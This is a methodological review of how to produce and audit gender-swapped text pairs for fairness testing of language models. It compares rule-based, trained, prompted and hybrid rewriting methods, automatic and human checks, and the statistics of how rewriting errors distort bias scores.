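| Rewrite | Words that differ from the human version | BLEU | Usable in a fairness test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Victor, one pronoun missed | 1 | 97.4 | No |
| King Jacob, everything correct | 4 | 89.7 | Yes |

People don't match each other perfectly either. When several workers rewrote the same short text, their versions had an average BLEU of 92.9 with one another. So the perturber's five word edits per text are probably a mix of harmless differences of taste and errors, but the average doesn't show how many there are of each.

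Qian and colleagues also report a BLEU of 88.0 during training, "measured against the source". If "the source" means the original text, this score is even less informative, because a program that copied its input would score 100.

The published examples suggest that the perturber is better than AugLy and TextFlint at telling people apart. In one, a woman bends to kiss her friend's cheek "before sliding in next to her". The perturber changed the woman to a man and kept the final "her", which refers to the friend. AugLy changed that pronoun too, and TextFlint changed nothing.

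Qian and colleagues had one expert check whether the original correct answer still applied to 125 of the perturber's rewritten examples, drawn from five language tasks. It did for 116 of them, and most of the exceptions came from problems in the source data. This is reassuring about the labels, but a label can stay correct even when the rewrite is poor. For example, "How many people lived in Warsaw in 1939?" became "How many women lived in Warsaw in 1939?" The accompanying sentence answered neither question, so the label stayed correct even though the question's meaning had changed.

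### Errors in the human rewrites

The perturber learned from rewrites written by people, and some of those contain mistakes. Four experts audited a random sample of 300 PANDA rewrites, with two experts checking each one. The table shows how often at least one of the two reported each kind of problem, and how often they agreed. If the agreement rate covers all 300 texts, these figures also show roughly how often both experts reported each problem.

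| Problem | Reported by at least one expert | Agreement | Reported by both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a fact about the world | 44.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% |
| Incomplete or incorrect rewrite | 25.7% | 84.0% | 9.7% |
| Unsuitable word marked in stage 1 | 18.7% | 88.0% | 6.7% |
| Typos or unnatural wording | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.3% |
| Not rewritten at all | 3.7% | 96.7% | 0.4% |

The second row matters most for consistency. Between a tenth and a quarter of the human rewrites were incomplete or incorrect, depending on whether both experts had to judge them faulty or only one. The most common fault was failing to change the whole coreference chain. Others included changing a woman to a non-binary person when the task asked for a man, and replacing the surname Spielberg with Jenkins, though surnames don't show gender.

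One of the incomplete rewrites comes from a passage that seems to be about Charles Darwin. The rewrite begins "In her second year he neglected his medical studies for natural history", and every later pronoun is still male, so it is unclear whose second year it was. Qian and colleagues explain that following every pronoun through a long chain is tiring, and that some pronouns are ambiguous. In "he saw his cat", for instance, the cat might belong to another man.

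These error rates are for the people, and the perturber's could be higher or lower. It could make more errors because it learned from faulty examples and adds mistakes of its own, or fewer because a network trained on many examples does not necessarily copy occasional mistakes. Vanmassenhove's network, for example, made fewer errors than the rules it had learned from. Finding out would require checking the perturber's output chain by chain.

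The audit should also make testers wary of using a single human rewrite as the correct answer. If a quarter of the reference texts are flawed, a program can lose points for a correct rewrite.

### Asking a general language model

A tester can now get a rewrite by describing the swap to a general language model in a few lines, without needing 98,583 examples. Most recent studies do it this way.

*Sense and Sensitivity*, the comparison of models with physicians, used GPT-4o for the rewriting. Its prompt contains a list of things to swap, an instruction to keep all other medical content exactly as written, and an example about a 66-year-old recovering from a hip replacement. Four words change in the example ("male", "he" twice and "his"), and the patient is the only person in it, so it doesn't show GPT-4o how to handle other people, such as a worried daughter or a second patient.

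The study removed cases that depend on sex by searching for words such as "pregnancy" and "prostate". The list also includes "period", "ultrasound" and "thyroid", so a literal search would exclude the case of a man who had coughed for a period of two weeks. A language model could probably identify cases that depend on sex better than a keyword search, if a clinician checked the results.

To guard against rewrites that changed the clinical details, the researchers repeated their analysis using only cases where most physicians made the same recommendation for both versions. This is sensible, but it would not exclude most incomplete swaps, because a physician who reads "his" once in a note about a woman will probably still send her for the same scan.

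Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took more trouble over the rewriting itself. He wanted to know whether language models summarise the needs of older men and women differently, and he had real notes by social workers in London. He used Llama 3 for the swap, in several steps:

1. Remove notes that would not describe a comparable situation after a swap, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy, and notes longer than 500 words.
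2. Ask Llama 3 to reproduce each remaining note exactly. In practice, this corrects typing, spelling and punctuation errors.
3. Ask Llama 3 to swap the gender in the corrected note.
4. Split both versions into sentences and count the words in each, ignoring very common words and gender words such as "man".
5. Discard the pair if the counts differ.

Step 2 is a clever solution to unwanted tidying. Rickman compares the swapped note with an already corrected one, so both have had the same treatment.

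Of the 2,030 notes that met the initial length requirement, 617 passed all the filters. Rickman found that Gemma, one of the models he tested, described men's health problems more directly than women's. The word counts make it unlikely that this happened because Llama 3 had dropped or added whole phrases during the swap. But they can't detect a missed pronoun, such as "her flat" in a note about Mr Smith, because "her" and "his" are both one word.

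### How often prompted swaps go wrong

Few studies measure this, but Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post into four versions, one for each combination of a male or female poster and a male or female other party. Two versions that differ only in one person's gender form a one-person swap.

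In a check of 50 rewrites, the other party had the intended gender in all 50, but the poster had it in only 46. The poster's gender is probably harder to change because they write as "I". It may appear only in a detail such as "28F" or "my wife thinks I'm a bad husband", and missing one word can leave it unchanged or unstated. With a sample of 50, the true failure rate for posters could plausibly be between 3% and 19%.

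A rewrite can also have the intended gender but be inconsistent. Crowdworkers judged 97.2% of a separate sample of 100 rewrites to be internally consistent. Each post needs four good versions, so if errors were independent, about 11% of posts would have at least one inconsistent version.

The true figure may be higher, because readers overlook errors. In the check of 50, the crowdworkers' majority vote on the other party's gender was right only 88% of the time, even though every rewrite had the gender right. Sharma and colleagues also made the task easier by keeping only posts with exactly one other party. A swap in a letter about three sisters would presumably go wrong more often. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best current models would probably do better.

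More instructions help only up to a point. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri and Mallireddy (2025) told GPT-4 to change only names, pronouns and similar cues, to add no facts and to avoid stereotypes. They still ran automatic checks on every output and had people review about 5% of those that passed, reasoning that instructions alone can't guarantee a correct result. One check looks for signs of the new group, such as the word "she", so a text with one "she" and one leftover "he" could pass it. They also asked for paraphrases, which add variety to training data but would ruin a fairness test, where the rest of the wording has to stay the same.

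### The dog and the Finnish woman

Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, wanted to swap the gender of every character in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby*. In July 2026 she gave ChatGPT the opening of *Gatsby* and the instruction "Swap only the gendered words and leave all other words unchanged". In one sentence, the narrator mentions a dog he had until "he ran away" and a Finnish woman who made his bed and cooked breakfast. ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but not the woman's.

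Draelos thinks ChatGPT did this because phrases about a man cooking breakfast are rare in its training data. One sentence can't establish that, since models sometimes miss a change for no obvious reason. But if a model tends to skip swaps that break a stereotype, its errors will be concentrated in the texts a fairness test most needs, such as those about male carers and female mechanics.

Draelos also argues that language models are the wrong tool because they choose words partly at random, whereas a gender swap has a right answer. This is less convincing, because a model can choose words partly at random and still be right almost every time. The argument depends on how often models fail, and she gives examples of failures but no rate. Her practical objection is better. When a model can change any word in a novel, someone has to proofread the entire novel against the original to find what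 it changed.

### Letting the model choose but not write

Her solution is to use rules for nearly all the rewriting and a language model only for cases the rules can't resolve. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to training data. It gives language models only small tasks that people can easily check or that are based on research into how language conveys stereotypes, so that the models have less chance to add their own biases.

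Draelos's program has a list of over 930 replacements, including every plural and possessive form, plus a list of new names for the characters, which she chooses herself. The program then swaps the names along with the other words. It changes each word at most once. The two ambiguous pronouns work like this:

1. A rule replaces each "her" with the placeholder "him/his", so that "Her coat is blue, and I like her" becomes "him/his coat is blue, and I like him/his".
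2. A language model lists the correct choices in order, in this case "his, him".
3. A rule puts them into the sentence.
4. Another rule checks that each choice is one of the two allowed, and records any failure in a log.

The model never edits the text itself, so it can't rename a character or improve the punctuation. Draelos concludes that the program never changes a genderless word, which is true of words that aren't on her list, but a listed word can also have a genderless meaning. The program changes "Count" to "Countess" only when it is capitalized, so "I count the apples" stays unchanged. A sentence that began "Count the apples" would presumably become "Countess the apples".

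Some pronoun errors don't appear in the log either. In *Gatsby*, "Daisy put her arm through his abruptly" became "David put his arm through her abruptly", where the last pronoun should be "hers". The check accepted "her" because it was one of the allowed choices, and Draelos found the mistake only by reading the book.

These are her results for the two novels:

| | *Pride and Prejudice* | *The Great Gatsby* |
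|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | 14,257 | 4,152 |
| Sentences | 7,104 | 3,407 |
| Sentences with a logged pronoun error | 0 | 4 |
| Sentences edited by hand | about 15 | about 38 |
| Share of sentences needing correction | 0.21% | 1.23% |

Draelos gives the last figure for *Gatsby* as 1%, but she divides the 42 sentences by the number of gendered words. Dividing by the number of sentences, as she does for *Pride and Prejudice*, gives 1.23%.

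Neither rate is an exact measure of missed swaps. Draelos read all of *Gatsby* but only long excerpts of *Pride and Prejudice*, so the lower rate may partly reflect less reading. Some of her edits were also matters of taste. When a man with shaving lather on his cheekbone became a woman, she moved the lather to the woman's ankle. That suits a novel about a world run by women, but moving the lather would be an error in a fairness test because it changes more than gender.

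If 1.23% of sentences need correction and the errors are independent, about 22% of 20-sentence letters will contain at least one error.

### Adapting the method to one person

Draelos swaps everyone, so her program never has to work out whom a word refers to. A test of how a model treats one person does need this, but the same approach could work. A program would find every gendered word and name, and ask a language model whether each one refers to the focal person, to somebody else or whether it is unclear. Rules would then make the changes. For the note about Mrs. Carter, with "husband" already replaced by "spouse", the record might look like this:

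| Word | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs. | the patient | Mr. |
| Denise | the patient | Marcus |
| Her (spouse) | the patient | His |
| (drove) her | the patient | him |
| Her (daughter) | the patient | His |
| daughter | somebody else | no change |
| she (wants a call) | somebody else | no change |

Draelos did not test this version, and it would still make mistakes. With seven questions per note and 99% accuracy on each, about 7% of notes would have an error if the errors were independent. But a tester can see each decision. If the model had decided that Mrs. Carter was the one who wanted a call, the last row would show it, and a clinician could correct that row without rereading the whole note. If the model marks a word as unclear, the tester can send it to a person or drop the text.

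### Which method to use

The studies use different texts and count different kinds of error, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. The table is a judgment based on how each method works and on the evidence so far.

| Method | Does it change every mention? | Does it change anything else? | Cost | How easy is it to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list and rules | Misses words that aren't on the list, often including names | Changes other people's words too | Very cheap once the list exists | Easy, because every change follows a known rule |
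| Coreference resolver and rules | Misses whatever the resolver misses | Changes other people if the resolver merges them | Cheap | Fairly easy, because the chain is there to read |
| Trained rewriter, such as the perturber | Often, but nobody has published a rate | Corrects spelling and capitals, and may change other words | Cheap to run, but expensive to train | Hard, because it gives no reasons for its changes |
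| Free prompting | Usually, with 46 of 50 posters and 50 of 50 other parties correct in one small check | Could change anything | Little preparation and one model call per text | Hard, for the same reason |
| Hybrid of rules and model choices | Depends on the list and on the model's answers | Only words on the list | More preparation and several small questions per text | Easiest, because it records each decision |

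A word list is enough for texts that mention only one person, provided that it has a reliable way to choose between "him" and "his" and also changes the name. There is little reason to use the perturber now that general models can do the same job and follow more detailed instructions, although it may still suit someone who has to rewrite millions of texts cheaply.

For texts about several people, the hybrid is the best choice if the tester has time for the preparation. Draelos estimates that swapping a novel by hand takes 48 to 122 hours, which her program reduces to a few hours of computer time. But with either method, choosing the characters' names and proofreading take another ten hours of human work. A hospital with a thousand short notes would need far fewer names per text, but it would need them for a thousand different patients.

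An easier compromise is to let a strong language model rewrite the text freely, then have a program compare the two versions word by word and reject any change not on a list of allowed pairs, such as "her" and "his" or "Denise" and "Marcus". This would block spelling corrections and changes like moving lather to an ankle. It would still miss the Finnish woman, because a word the model failed to change is the same in both versions.

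## Checking the rewritten pairs

Whichever method a tester uses, some pairs will be faulty. Programs can check every pair, but each kind of check misses certain faults, so people also need to read a sample and count the remaining faults.

The Mrs. Reed text makes a good test case. Its correct rewrite is:

> Mr. Reed told the nurse that his son would drive him home. The nurse said she would call him.

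The table shows four kinds of rewriting error and whether each of five automatic checks would catch them. The entries are based on how the checks work, not on an experiment.

| Mistake in the copy | Word comparison | Search for leftovers | Swapping back | Sentence structure | Second resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "Mrs." changes | No | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| The nurse's "she" also becomes "he" | No | No | Sometimes | No | Usually |
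| "Her son" becomes "him son" | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Call" becomes "phone" | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

### Checks that only look at words

The word-by-word comparison against a list of allowed changes should run first, because it costs almost nothing.

Besides corrected spellings, the comparison would reject some rewrites that read well. The prompt that Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o includes a model answer for a post by a man whose pregnant wife says she is exhausted. His sister tells the wife to stop complaining. In the female version, the poster herself is pregnant, and her brother tells her to stop complaining. The new story is consistent and everyone has the intended gender, but the poster is now the target of the criticism instead of a bystander, which makes the pair faulty for a study of who deserves blame. The comparison would catch this because no sensible list of allowed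 changes would let "my wife" become "I".

The comparison can't detect a listed change made in the wrong place. It allows "she" to become "he" even when "she" refers to the nurse rather than the person being rewritten.

The next step is to search for leftovers, which are gendered words that are the same in both versions. A text that mentions only one person should have none. The correct rewrite of the Mrs. Reed text has three acceptable leftovers: "son", "she" and the last "him". The version that changes only "Mrs." has five leftovers. So in texts about several people, someone still has to decide whom each leftover refers to.

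The search also depends on its word list. Görge and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate more than 1,100 female terms and 1,300 male ones, and a human reviewer cut these to 142 pairs. An established list had 171 pairs after the same review, but the generated list contained only about 56% of them. Most of the missing words are probably rare, but a tester might as well combine several lists.

Swapping back means running the rewriter on the copy and comparing the result with the original. This check misses more errors than one might expect. If a program changes "Mrs." to "Mr." but misses both uses of "her", it can change "Mr." back to "Mrs." and match the original exactly. The swap in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* would likewise turn a mistake such as "He gave him number" back into the original sentence, so the comparison would not reveal it.

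Swapping back also flags some correct rewrites as errors. Draelos deliberately makes some replacements one-way. Her program changes "mayoress" to "mayor" but leaves "mayor" alone, because a modern reader would find "mayoress" odd. A text containing "mayoress" would therefore never return to its original form.

The check is more useful when the rewriter relies on a coreference resolver. If the rewriter has wrongly made the nurse a man, every pronoun in the copy is male, and the resolver may assign the pronouns to different people when the copy is converted back. A mismatch with the original then shows that the text is hard to interpret and that a person should read it.

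### HInter compares sentence structure

Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, check sentence structure on a very large scale. Their program, HInter, looks for bias against people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women. It works in three steps:

1. It searches each text for words from a dictionary of 116 race words, 230 gender words and 98 body words, drawn from social media posts. It replaces one word from each of two categories with a listed alternative, such as "black man" with "white woman". Each combination of replacements gives a separate copy, called a *mutant*.
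2. It splits the original and the mutant into sentences and runs a parser on both. The parser gives each word a part of speech and a label for its grammatical link to another word. If the labels don't match, HInter discards the mutant.
3. It gives the surviving mutants to the model. If the answer differs from the answer to the original, HInter records a bias.

The match in step 2 must be exact if the two sentences are the same length. If one is longer, HInter allows as many mismatches as there are extra words, so "man" can become "disabled man". In one published example, it discards a mutant because it has "him" where the original has "his".

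HInter made about 132 million mutants from film reviews and four collections of legal texts, and discarded 129 million of them, or 97.58%. Across 18 models, 14.61% of the surviving tests that changed two attributes got a different answer.

Many of the 97.58% of mutants that the check discarded must have been usable. One mismatched label is enough to discard an entire document, and parsers sometimes label a good sentence differently after a harmless change. Souani and colleagues support the check with scores from Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker. Surviving mutants averaged 79.50%, compared with 78.73% for the original texts. Discarded mutants averaged 73.40%, only about five points below the 78.44% average for their originals.

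Souani and colleagues also ran the discarded mutants through 16 of the models. These mutants changed 7,604,247 answers, compared with 779,224 for the survivors. The researchers count a bias as a false positive whenever the parse doesn't match, without checking whether the sentence is sound. By that measure, 90.71% of the apparent biases would be fake.

The numbers even point the other way. HInter discarded about 40 times as many mutants as it kept, but the discarded ones changed only about ten times as many answers. They therefore seem to have changed answers less often than the survivors, which is odd if they were mostly broken. (The comparison is rough, because the two counts don't cover exactly the same texts. Length may also explain it, since long texts fail the check more often and one changed word matters less in them.)

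Some faulty pairs also pass the check. In one pair published as a bias, the rewrite changes a reviewer's description of *The Aristocats* from "so funny and cute" to "so funny and manly", and the "people" who haven't seen it become "non-masculine people". GPT-3.5 changed its label from positive to negative. Because "manly" describes the film rather than a person, the pair is weak evidence of how the model treats anyone. It passes because "cute" and "manly" are both adjectives in the same position, so the parses match.

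A matching parse doesn't show that the pronouns refer to the right people either. Take the half-swapped sentence:

> Mr. Reed told the nurse that her son would drive her home.

Every word has the same label as in the original. The first "her" is still a possessive attached to "son", and the second is still the object of "drive". The parser records that the son is "hers", but not whether "her" refers to Mrs. Reed or the nurse. The correct version, with "his son" and "drive him", also has the same labels. Comparing structure is a good way to find errors like "him son", but little else.

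### Comparing coreference chains

A tester can run a coreference resolver on both versions to check whom the words refer to. Each pronoun should refer to the same person before and after the rewrite, and every changed word should refer to the focal person in the original.

In the half-swapped sentence, a good resolver links both uses of "her" to Mrs. Reed in the original and to the nurse in the copy, which reveals the mistake. But it has to be a different resolver from the one used to make the pair. If the rewriter missed the pronouns because its resolver linked them to the nurse, the same resolver will probably link them to the nurse again in both versions, and the chains will match.

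Correct pairs can also fail the check because of resolver errors. In the full swap, for example, a resolver may link the last "him" to Mr. Reed instead of his son. Suppose a text has ten mentions and the resolver gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors in the two versions were independent, it would make at least one error on a third of correct pairs (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). In practice it will often make the same error in both versions, so it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults. The false alarms are still worth reading, because a text that causes resolver errors may also cause errors in the model being tested.

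### Asking a language model to judge

Görge and colleagues use a language model to judge the sentences they rewrite in training data. The model is given the original and rewritten sentences, and labels the rewritten one VALID if it is factually and grammatically correct. The prompt gives "The man is pregnant" as an example of an INVALID sentence.

It doesn't check whom the words refer to. One of its VALID examples turns "he marveled at her energy" into "she marveled at her energy", which could now mean that the woman marveled at her own energy. In another, a woman who wanted a celebrity boyfriend now wants a celebrity girlfriend, so the rewrite changed her partner's gender instead of hers.

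An earlier prompt in the same pipeline contains a more obvious mistake. The prompt is for having a language model choose the best replacement for a word. One worked example uses the sentence "The Christians gathered for worship", but all the candidate replacements are singular. The example answer is "Buddhist", with the explanation that every option works grammatically and that "Buddhist gathered for worship" flows well. A model that follows this example will produce errors that the judge has to catch.

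Even so, the pipeline did much better than a plain word swap when one person reviewed 100 sentences for each attribute:

| | Correct decisions, plain swap | Correct decisions, full pipeline | Sentences rewritten, plain swap | Sentences rewritten, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 38% | 16% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 34% | 2% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 30% | 6% |

A correct decision can be a good rewrite or a justified refusal to rewrite. For age, the full pipeline rewrote only 2% of the sentences, so most of the 78% of decisions that were correct may be refusals. The figures don't show how many of its rewrites were good.

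A tester would do better to ask the judge a narrower question. *ProText* has a language model list each pronoun beside the name, title or occupation it refers to, reporting what the text contains, not what it should. To check a pair, a tester could ask for such a list for each version separately, covering everyone in the text, and compare the lists with a program. The list for the original should include "Mrs. Reed: her", and the list for the half-swapped copy should include "the nurse: her". *ProText* leaves out nouns such as "husband", so the tester would have to add them.

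The judge needs testing as well. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge keeps its verdict after an edit that doesn't matter and changes it after a small edit that does. Agreement with human labels isn't enough, because predictors that read only the answers' surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A tester can measure both abilities by taking 100 pairs that people have found correct, planting one fault in a copy of each, and running the judge on the originals and the copies. The results on both sets are necessary, since a judge that rejects everything would catch all the planted faults.

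With these two rates, the tester can also correct the judge's count, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Let *q*₁ be the share of sound pairs that the judge passes, *q*₀ the share of faulty pairs that it rejects, and *p* the share of all pairs that it passes. The true share of sound pairs, *θ*, is then:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose that 960 of 1,000 pairs are sound, and that the judge passes 90% of sound pairs and rejects 70% of faulty ones. It will pass 864 sound pairs and 12 faulty ones, 876 in all. The raw pass rate of 87.6% implies that 12.4% of pairs are faulty, about three times the true 4%. The formula corrects the pass rate to the true 96%. If the tester keeps only the pairs that the judge passed, the share of faulty pairs falls from 4% to 1.4%, but the tester also loses 96 sound pairs.

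*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates on one system hold for another. Error rates may also differ between swap directions. A judge may be better at finding a stray "her" in a text about a man than a stray "his" in a text about a woman, so the tester should insert errors in both kinds of text.

### What to ask human readers

People should read a random sample of the pairs that have passed the automatic checks. A vague question such as "Is this a good rewrite?" invites them to judge the style. It is better to show them the copy first, without the original, and ask them to write a name beside every pronoun. Then they see both versions and answer these questions:

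- Does every pronoun refer to the same person in both versions?
- Does any word still give the focal person's old gender?
- Has anyone else's gender changed?
- Has anything else changed?
- Should a fair model give both versions the same answer?

Two people should read each pair independently, because one reader will miss errors or object to things that are fine. The audit by Qian and colleagues showed that the measured error rate can depend heavily on whether one reader's objection is enough to count as an error. Their crowdworkers agreed with each other on 95% of words, but most words in a rewrite never change, so agreement could be high even if they often disagreed about the words that do.

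A second reader also lets us estimate how many faults both readers missed. Suppose Ana finds 10 faulty pairs and Ben finds 9, and 7 of these are the same. Together they have found 12. Ben found 7 of Ana's 10, so he seems to notice about 70% of faults, which suggests a total of 9 / 0.7, or about 13. They probably both missed one faulty pair. The true number may be higher, because some faults are hard for anyone to see.

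When the readers disagree about a pair, they should discuss it. Görge and colleagues removed a benchmark sentence only if two annotators had both flagged it, so a faulty sentence would stay in if only one of them noticed the fault.

### How many pairs to read

If the readers find 12 faulty pairs in a sample of 300, the best estimate is that 4% of all pairs are faulty. But another sample of 300 might contain 8 or 17. The usual way to show this uncertainty is a 95% interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate for about 95% of samples.

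The textbook formula for such an interval works badly here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that it shrinks to zero width when every result is the same, so a tester who found no faults would report a rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on small samples and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data:

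$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of faulty pairs in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96. For 12 faulty pairs in a sample of 300, the interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%.

If the readers find no faults in 300 pairs, the true fault rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 sound pairs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

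| Pairs read | 95% interval if 4% are faulty | Highest plausible rate if none are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% to 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 2.3% to 6.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% to 5.4% | 0.3% |

Checking 50 pairs is enough to discover that a rewriter is terrible, but not to show that it is good. Three hundred pairs is a reasonable minimum if the tester expects a flip rate of several per cent, but even that is too few to measure a difference of one percentage point between two groups.

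A single overall rate can also hide where the faults are. Imagine 1,000 rewritten notes, of which 700 mention one person and 300 mention several. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 90 of the harder notes. Instead, the tester could read 150 of each kind:

| Notes | Faulty pairs found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2 of 150 | 1.3% | 0.4% to 4.7% |
| Several people | 16 of 150 | 10.7% | 6.7% to 16.6% |

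The overall rate has to reflect how common each kind of note is, so it is 0.7 × 1.3% + 0.3 × 10.7%, or about 4.1%. Dividing 18 by 300 ignores this weighting and gives 6%. The tester can now rewrite the harder notes again, or have someone read all 300.

It is also worth splitting the sample by chain length and by the direction of the swap, because long chains offer more chances for a mistake and "her" is harder to replace than "he". But splitting a sample of 300 pairs in two by each of these features and by the number of people makes eight groups of only 37 or 38 pairs. Even if a tester finds no faults in a group of that size, its true fault rate could still be 8%. A tester who can't read more pairs should split them only by the feature most likely to matter, which is usually the number of people.

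### What to record and publish

The readers should record the kind and number of faults they find. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a collection of stereotype tests in Bangla, offers a model. It checked for five pitfalls from a 2021 inventory by Blodgett and colleagues, counted the sentences each one affected, and corrected them by hand. It kept a sentence only if at least three annotators agreed on it. The inventory concerns stereotype benchmarks, so the last column adapts it to counterfactual pairs.

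| Pitfall | Sentences affected in *BanStereoSet* | What to look for in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| The stereotype is harmless or irrelevant | 47 | A different answer would not be unfair |
| A stereotype about a broad group is applied to a narrower one | 9 | "Lutheran" becomes "Jewish", so a denomination turns into a whole religion |
| The changed sentence doesn't express the intended contrast | 15 | An incomplete or overreaching swap |
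| The groups aren't comparable | 58 | "Australian" becomes "Black" |
| The text is unnatural | 35 | "Buddhist gathered for worship" |

A published test should give enough detail for someone else to judge the pairs. Young and Matthews do this well in their triage study. They list what stays the same in both versions, including the main complaint, vital signs and allergies. The original dataset also still includes the 22 cases they couldn't pair, so others can see what is missing.

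For the hospital with Mrs. Carter's note, a full report might contain the following. The numbers are invented, but they match the sample above.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification | One-person swap from woman to man or man to woman; name changes too; partners become "spouse" |
| Rewriting method | Name and version of the model, with the full prompt and word lists |
| Texts dropped before rewriting | 110 of 1,200, because the patient's sex bears on urgency |
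| Pairs rejected by automatic checks | 90 of 1,090, of which 70 mention several people |
| Accuracy of the model judge | Share of sound pairs passed and planted faults caught, with intervals and the number of pairs used |
| Human audit | 300 pairs, two readers each, with the questions they answered and how often they agreed |
| Faulty pairs | 1.3% of notes about one person and 10.7% of notes about several, with intervals |
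| Kinds of fault | 11 incomplete swaps, 4 overreaching swaps and 3 other changes |

The line about rejected pairs is easy to leave out. If the checks mostly reject notes about several people, the remaining pairs provide less evidence about those notes, as with BiasFinder's filter.

The tester should also publish the pairs themselves, or invented examples if the real ones contain private details. Readers can see that the *Aristocats* pair is faulty because Souani and colleagues printed it.

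## How rewriting errors distort a bias score

The error in the flip rate depends on how many pairs are faulty and on how the tested model answers them. A tester who knows only that 4% of the pairs are faulty therefore can't say how far off the flip rate is.

### An equation for the damage

Let *e* be the share of faulty pairs, *F* the flip rate on the sound pairs and *G* the flip rate on the faulty ones. Out of *N* pairs, (1 − *e*)*N* are sound, and a share *F* of those flip. The other *eN* are faulty, and a share *G* of those flip. Adding up the flips and dividing by *N* gives:

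$$\text{observed flip rate} = (1-e)F + eG$$

Subtracting *F* from both sides gives the size of the error:

$$\text{observed flip rate} - F = e\,(G - F)$$

So faulty pairs raise the score if the model flips on them more often than on sound pairs, and lower it if the model flips on them less often. Here are some made-up cases:

| | *F* | *G* | *e* | Observed flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3% | 25% | 4% | 3.9% |
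| Concealment | 10% | 2% | 20% | 8.4% |
| False difference: nurses | 3% | 25% | 4% | 3.9% |
| False difference: mechanics | 3% | 25% | 12% | 5.6% |

A bad rewrite inflates the bias score when it changes what the text means. A model that reads the half-swapped letter about Mr. Reed should change its answer about whether he has a ride home, so *G* can be high even for an excellent model. In the first row, faulty pairs are 4% of all pairs but produce about a quarter of the flips.

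A rewriting program can conceal bias when the words it misses still reveal the person's original gender. Suppose it changes every pronoun in a job reference but leaves "Elizabeth" and "chairwoman". The model may still treat the candidate as a woman and give the same answer as before. If the program misses the only gendered word in a text, the copy is identical to the original, and a deterministic model will give the same answer to both.

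In the last two rows, the model is equally sensitive to gender in nurses and mechanics, but the tester would report a higher flip rate for mechanics because the program made three times as many mistakes on them. The invented hospital audit, which found faults in 1.3% of notes about one person and 10.7% of notes about several, would show the same kind of false difference. With *F* at 3% and *G* at 25%, the flip rates would be 3.3% and 5.4%, and the hospital might conclude that its model is more biased when a note mentions several people.

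Errors can also bias the score in one direction. Suppose a tester uses a program to swap the gender in 1,000 job applications from women and 1,000 from men. The program makes errors in 8% of the women's applications, because "her" is hard to replace, and in 2% of the men's. The tested model favors neither gender. It changes its decision on 4% of the correctly rewritten pairs, half in each direction, and also marks down a quarter of the faulty copies for bad English.

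| | Men's version rated worse | Women's version rated worse |
|---|---|---|
| Flips on 1,900 sound pairs | 38 | 38 |
| Flips on 100 botched copies | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 43 |

The ratio between the totals is 1.35, about the same as the 1.34 that Young and Matthews found for Gemini 3 Flash's triage ratings, but here the rewriting program caused the whole difference.

### Working back to the true rate

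Usually a tester has an estimate of *e* from an audit but doesn't know *G*. Since *G* must lie between 0 and 1, the equation still limits what *F* can be:

$$\frac{\text{observed} - e}{1-e} \;\le\; F \;\le\; \frac{\text{observed}}{1-e}$$

If the observed rate is 12% and 4% of the pairs are faulty, *F* is between 8.3% and 12.5%, so the errors don't matter much. If the observed rate is 3.9%, *F* could be anything from zero to 4.1%, because every flip might come from a faulty pair. So a flip rate lower than the fault rate doesn't by itself prove that the model flips on any sound pair.

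It is better to look at the audited pairs directly. If readers found 12 faulty pairs in a sample of 300, the tester can calculate the flip rate on the other 288. The 12 are too few to estimate *G* well, but the tester can repair them and run the model on them again.

The repairs matter because faulty pairs tend to come from long texts with several people in them, where a model might flip more often even after a perfect rewrite. If *H* is the flip rate on the faulty pairs after repair, the tester wants the rate (1 − *e*)*F* + *eH*, and the errors have shifted the measured rate from this by *e*(*G* − *H*). Dropping the faulty pairs leaves *F*, which describes only the texts that the program could rewrite correctly.

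### Resolvers and the surgeon riddle

The program's mistakes create a false difference between groups only if it makes more of them on one group than on another. There is a good deal of evidence that coreference resolvers do this, although most of it is old.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) begins with a well-known riddle. A man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because "he's my son". Most people reportedly fail to realise that the surgeon is the boy's mother. A rule-based resolver from Stanford made a similar error in one sentence, linking a male or neutral pronoun to "the surgeon" but not the female one.

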